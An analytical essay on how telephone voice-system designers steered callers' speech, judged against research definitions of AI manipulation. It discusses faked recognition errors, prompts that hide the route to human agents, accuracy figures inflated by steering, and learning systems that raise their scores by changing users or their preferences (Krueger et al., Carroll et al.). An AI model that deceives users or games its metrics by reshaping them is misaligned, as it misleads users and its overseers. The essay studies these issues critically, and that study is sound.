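Designers of telephone systems were open with each other about trying to change how callers spoke. Zoltan-Ford stated the aim in the title of her 1991 paper, and Levitan titled part of a thesis proposal "Influencing user behavior". Stoyanchev and Stent concluded that dialogue systems "can guide users' word choice". In her Speech Technology column "Getting Users to Do What We Want", Susan Hura told working designers that they had "an arsenal of techniques" for coaxing callers into the kind of speech a system needs.

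These publications were for other professionals, and callers were unlikely to read them. Hura said that designers must inform users when the technology requires unnatural behavior, but that they could usually influence callers enough "without calling attention to it". People follow many conversational conventions unconsciously, so a prompt can rely on those instead of giving instructions. A caller who hears "Tell me the date of service, like March 14, 2008" learns one way to say a date, but not that the designer chose the example to keep callers from saying it in other ways.

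When designers are open with other professionals about a method, other designers can criticize it and researchers can test it, but this doesn't give callers a chance to object.

### What counts as manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, discuss four elements that a definition might include:

- **Incentive:** influencing people would increase the reward the system receives in training.
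- **Intent:** the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective.
- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** on one account, people would have been better off if the system had not acted.

They don't settle on a definition, because each element is hard to measure, but they think covertness is probably necessary. In their view, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if not.

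Most telephone systems had no training reward and did no planning, since people wrote their prompts by hand. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that incentive and intent can instead come from a system's designers, the product's purpose, or foreseeable effects. By that standard, any prompt a designer worded to suit a recognizer involved both incentive and intent. Covertness and harm are therefore more useful for distinguishing between prompts.

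*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as "hidden influence", which means intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying. This philosophical definition is narrower because it requires a decision and a weakness, but broader because the person need not end up worse off. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level may be manipulating its customers, even though they eat better and the benefit may justify it. A nutrition label isn't manipulation under this definition, because its influence on what people eat is open.

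### Four ways of steering a caller

The two definitions give different results for four methods that designers and researchers used.

| Method | Incentive and intent | Covertness | Influence on a decision | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken menu | Yes | Low | Limits the options | Small, unless an option is missing |
| Silently chosen synonym | Yes | High | Almost none | Very small |
| Unexplained rejection | Yes, if deliberate | Partial | Pressure to rephrase | Lost time |
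| Faked recognition error | Yes | High | Works through a false belief | Lost time and some risk of a wrong answer |

A menu openly influences callers' wording by telling them which words to use. Its omissions are a bigger concern. Carroll and colleagues point out that a search engine could have coercive power over people who depend on it if it hid results to serve its own objectives. A menu that never mentions a human agent can have similar power over callers who don't know another way to reach one. A test based only on covertness could miss this. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) makes the general point that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but can sometimes mislead.

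Silently switching to a synonym is the reverse case, since it is highly covert but does little harm. When Noctívago's prompts replaced one Portuguese word for "next" with another, callers had no particular reason to notice. But choosing between the two words is hardly a decision in Susser and colleagues' sense, and copying a partner's language is a normal part of conversation and not obviously a weakness. Zoltan-Ford cites an analysis of 61 of President Kennedy's news conferences, which found that longer questions from reporters went with longer answers. Few people would call that manipulation, though the reporters presumably weren't trying to lengthen his answers, whereas the designers did intend to change callers' words.

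Callers may also be able to detect this influence if they think about it. In the Swedish vacation experiment, half of the participants noticed that they were reusing the system's words.

When a system rejects a request without explanation, callers know that the request failed but not which rule it broke. Susser and colleagues mention a rival definition of manipulation as pressure, in which a person can still refuse to comply but faces a penalty for it. Unexplained rejection fits that definition better than it fits hidden influence, because the penalty is having to ask again.

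It also matters whether the error message is true. "I don't understand" is true when a phrase is outside the grammar. In Zoltan-Ford's experiment it was false, because the hidden experimenter had understood the request and the program was designed to reject it.

The faked recognition error is the clearest case of manipulation. Let's Go confirmed a time that callers had not said, to get them to say the time again. Both papers treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and Susser and colleagues give the example of getting your partner to clean the house by falsely telling them that their mother is coming to visit. Callers to Let's Go likewise made a sensible decision based on something false. They couldn't easily have discovered the trick, because the system made so many real mistakes.

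*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by an AI system as covertly steering people toward an objective hidden from them. The faked error meets this definition too, because its purpose was to study callers' wording. The synonym probably doesn't, since most callers would assume that a speech system is trying to recognize what they say. The paper also describes a much more serious experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people toward harmful financial and emotional decisions. By comparison, a caller to Let's Go lost a few seconds and might have gotten the wrong bus time.

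### Testing the defense of steering

One can defend steering by arguing that callers want to be understood, that steering changes only their wording, that the effect is brief, and that the company and the caller have the same goal. Each of these claims is true of some services.

Callers want to be understood, and many welcome guidance. In Speech Technology's *But Is It Natural*, Hura describes a "deer in the headlights" effect, in which people fall silent after an open question because they don't know what to say. An example phrase helps these callers do what they already want to do.

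People can want to be understood and still dislike having to change how they speak. Some participants in Liang and Wassink's survey felt awkward or inadequate when they changed their speech for a machine. For recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues discuss asking people beforehand what influence they want and asking afterward whether they approve of the result. The train-timetable system TOOT came close to asking beforehand when it let callers choose between strict and free questions.

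Steering changes only the wording when a caller replaces one word for "next" with another. A menu can also change what the caller tells the system, since someone who wants to disconnect a phone because of the cost may have to choose "moving" or "other".

Hura's column also describes steering that goes beyond wording. Some callers ask for an agent right away, but the company needs to know which agent to send them to. Hura compares two prompts for getting this information:

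- The first promises a transfer once the caller has chosen an option, then repeats the menu the caller has just heard.
- The second promises to find an agent, but asks the caller to say first which of four things they need help with.

One worked very well and the other failed badly, but Hura didn't say which until a later column. She justifies the extra question by saying it can keep the caller from being sent to the wrong person. That is reasonable, but these callers have already made a decision, and the prompt delays carrying it out. Hura acknowledges that they may find this annoying.

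Most calls are short and the effect is brief, but some researchers wanted it to last. Levitan planned to count it as a success if callers did not return to a speaking style that caused errors. Raux and Eskenazi saw non-native callers as language learners and hoped they would pick up idiomatic expressions from the bus system. They cite a study by Bortfeld and Brennan in which non-native speakers learned such expressions by working on tasks with native speakers.

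Whether a caller would have wanted to learn a phrase matters more than how long the effect of steering lasts. A lasting change can be useful, as when a visitor learns to ask "When does the bus leave?" and can use the question with people too, while Speech Graffiti's "theater is Manor" is useful only with machines. Even a brief effect can do harm if it leads a caller to choose the wrong service.

The claim that the caller and the company share a goal is the weakest one when the company is trying to avoid paying for an agent. The Pittsburgh bus line took calls when no operators were on duty, so steering callers did not keep them from a person. A company with agents available has a financial reason to keep callers away from them. CustomerZone360's *Why We Hate Our Callers* describes human operators as "very expensive" but says callers prefer them, at least until all the operators are busy. It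 also says keypad menus can "trap" callers.

Suppose a company judges its telephone line by the share of calls that never reach an agent, and it tests a prompt that no longer mentions agents. The figures below are invented.

| Outcome, per 1,000 callers | Prompt mentions agents | Prompt does not |
|---|---|---|
| The system helps the caller | 600 | 640 |
| An agent helps the caller | 300 | 160 |
| The caller hangs up without help | 100 | 200 |
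| **Calls that never reach an agent** | **70%** | **84%** |
| **Callers who get help** | **90%** | **80%** |

The new prompt helps 40 more people use the automated service, but twice as many callers give up. It is still a clear success by the company's measure.

This conflict was public by 2006, when Paul English was campaigning to make it easier for callers to reach a person. Opus Research's *SpeechTEK 2006 in Plain English* (2006) reports that his recommendations included making it more obvious how to leave an automated system and sending frustrated callers to a human. It also reports that Microsoft and Nuance had joined his GetHuman effort.

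Paul English was known for a "cheat sheet" on getting past automated telephone lines, which the industry calls interactive voice response (IVR) systems. In Speech Technology's *MTI Releases Its "Top Five Ways to Keep Your Company Name Off..."*, the vendor Message Technologies advised companies to let callers reach an agent by pressing zero or saying "get human", and to be honest with them that automation helped keep prices low. Callers may well want low prices, so they partly share the companies' goal, but someone with an urgent problem may still need an agent.

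Susser and colleagues would not accept the defense even if all four claims were true. They argue that manipulation harms people even when it serves their own goals, because it leaves them unable to understand why they acted as they did. This objection is serious when the influence is on what someone buys or how they vote, but much weaker when it is on which synonym they use, since people rarely reflect on why they chose one ordinary word over another, and most would probably not mind learning the reason.

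Telling callers more could remove some of the doubt, but it can also make them harder to steer. In one NYNEX trial, a greeting that identified the service as automated led more customers to say things other than digits. A prompt that begins "You can say" avoids most of this problem because it steers callers while telling them the choice is limited.

### What a higher score measures

Steering also changes the meaning of performance figures. Suppose that callers give either short or long answers. The share of answers that the recognizer gets right is:

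A = s × a(short) + (1 − s) × a(long)

Here, *s* is the share of answers that are short, and each *a* is the recognizer's accuracy on that kind of answer. A better recognizer raises the accuracies, while a prompt that encourages short answers raises *s*. In this made-up example, a company changes both:

| Prompt and recognizer | Short answers | Accuracy on short answers | Accuracy on long answers | Overall accuracy |
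|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt, old recognizer | 60% | 90% | 50% | 74% |
| Old prompt, new recognizer | 60% | 90% | 55% | 76% |
| New prompt, old recognizer | 80% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| New prompt, new recognizer | 80% | 90% | 55% | 83% |

The final 83 percent is a valid measure of how well the recognizer works with this service's callers and prompt. Callers benefit from the improvement whatever caused it. But most of the nine-point increase comes from callers giving shorter answers, so it would be a mistake to present it as progress in speech recognition. The figure also doesn't predict how the recognizer would do with another company's prompt, or with callers who keep giving long answers.

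Steering can also make a better recognizer look less valuable. The new recognizer adds two points with the old prompt but only one with the new prompt, because fewer callers give the long answers it handles better. A company that already steers its callers would have less reason to pay for the upgrade, although callers who still give long answers would need it as much as before.

Researchers can separate the effect of callers adapting from the effect of changes to the system by testing different versions of the system on the same recordings. Raux and Eskenazi did this with 449 utterances from non-native speakers and 452 from native speakers. Adding non-native speech to the language model's training data lowered its perplexity by 23.6 percent on the non-native set and 12.1 percent on the native set. The recorded callers could not have adapted, so the improvement had to come from the model.

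Recordings contain answers to an old prompt, so they can't show how people will respond to a new one. A company could test the recognizer on recordings and the whole service on live calls, while still playing the old prompt to a small random group of callers. If that group's answers also changed, the new prompt would not be the only cause.

Measures of the whole service also need careful interpretation. In Lisbon, the share of successful calls rose, but so did the share of calls that ended with a wrong answer.

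### Systems that gain by changing their users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, describe a similar problem in systems that recommend content. A system's score for predicting clicks can rise because its predictions improve or because people become easier to predict. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, such as a change in its users. In news recommendation, they consider improving a score through such a change a form of cheating, because the algorithm has changed the task instead of solving it.

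They don't object to every such change. A collision alarm is meant to prevent collisions, and it does so by changing how drivers behave. By the same reasoning, a bus line may get callers to add "p.m." if this helps them get the right bus time. Doing so would be cheating if the purpose were to show that the recognizer could handle whatever people normally say.

Telephone designers knew they were changing users, whereas Krueger and colleagues worried about designers who change users without knowing it. The researchers call an incentive hidden when a learning program behaves as if the incentive weren't there, and they tested whether a change in training could reveal it.

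In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess was zero for both. But guessing more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable, and therefore easier to predict later. With ordinary training, the program did not exploit this. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained several copies of the program and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. In some of these runs, programs learned to accept a less accurate guess to make later predictions easier.

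The researchers also simulated a recommendation service, where the outer loop made users' interests change sooner, faster and more. As a remedy, they moved each program between separate copies of its environment, so that it would not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommendation service.

Knott and colleagues proposed a method for testing call-router prompts that has a similar outer loop, which favors prompts that change callers' behavior in useful ways. The similarity is limited because the designers wanted this effect and, as with NJFun, controlled which prompts the program could use. The danger would be greater if a company let software write its own prompts and rewarded it for keeping callers away from human agents, because the software might find ways to do so that nobody intended.

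Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider systems that change what people want. Most training methods assume that a person's preferences are fixed. Their model lets preferences change, so the same person may rate the same action differently at different times. One possible goal for a system is to maximize the sum of these ratings:

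U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

At each step *t*, the system takes action *a* in situation *s*, which leads to the next situation. *R* is the person's rating, and *θ* is their state of mind at that moment, including preferences and beliefs.

In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later exposure +100. Over three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the total will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he originally didn't want this.

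Using only Bob's original preferences would solve the problem here, but it could also stop a person from changing in ways they would later value. The researchers compared eight possible goals and found that each either risked encouraging undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. Limiting how far ahead a system plans can only partly help.

Steering a caller's words usually avoids this difficulty because the caller's goal stays the same. Someone who switches to another word for "next" still wants the same bus and would judge the answer as before. The comparison is closer when a company relies on callers' satisfaction. Zoltan-Ford's restricted users said they had not felt hampered, but they had already adapted to the program by then. Similarly, callers who have learned that asking for a person doesn't work may stop asking, and the company could mistake this for a preference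 for the automated service.
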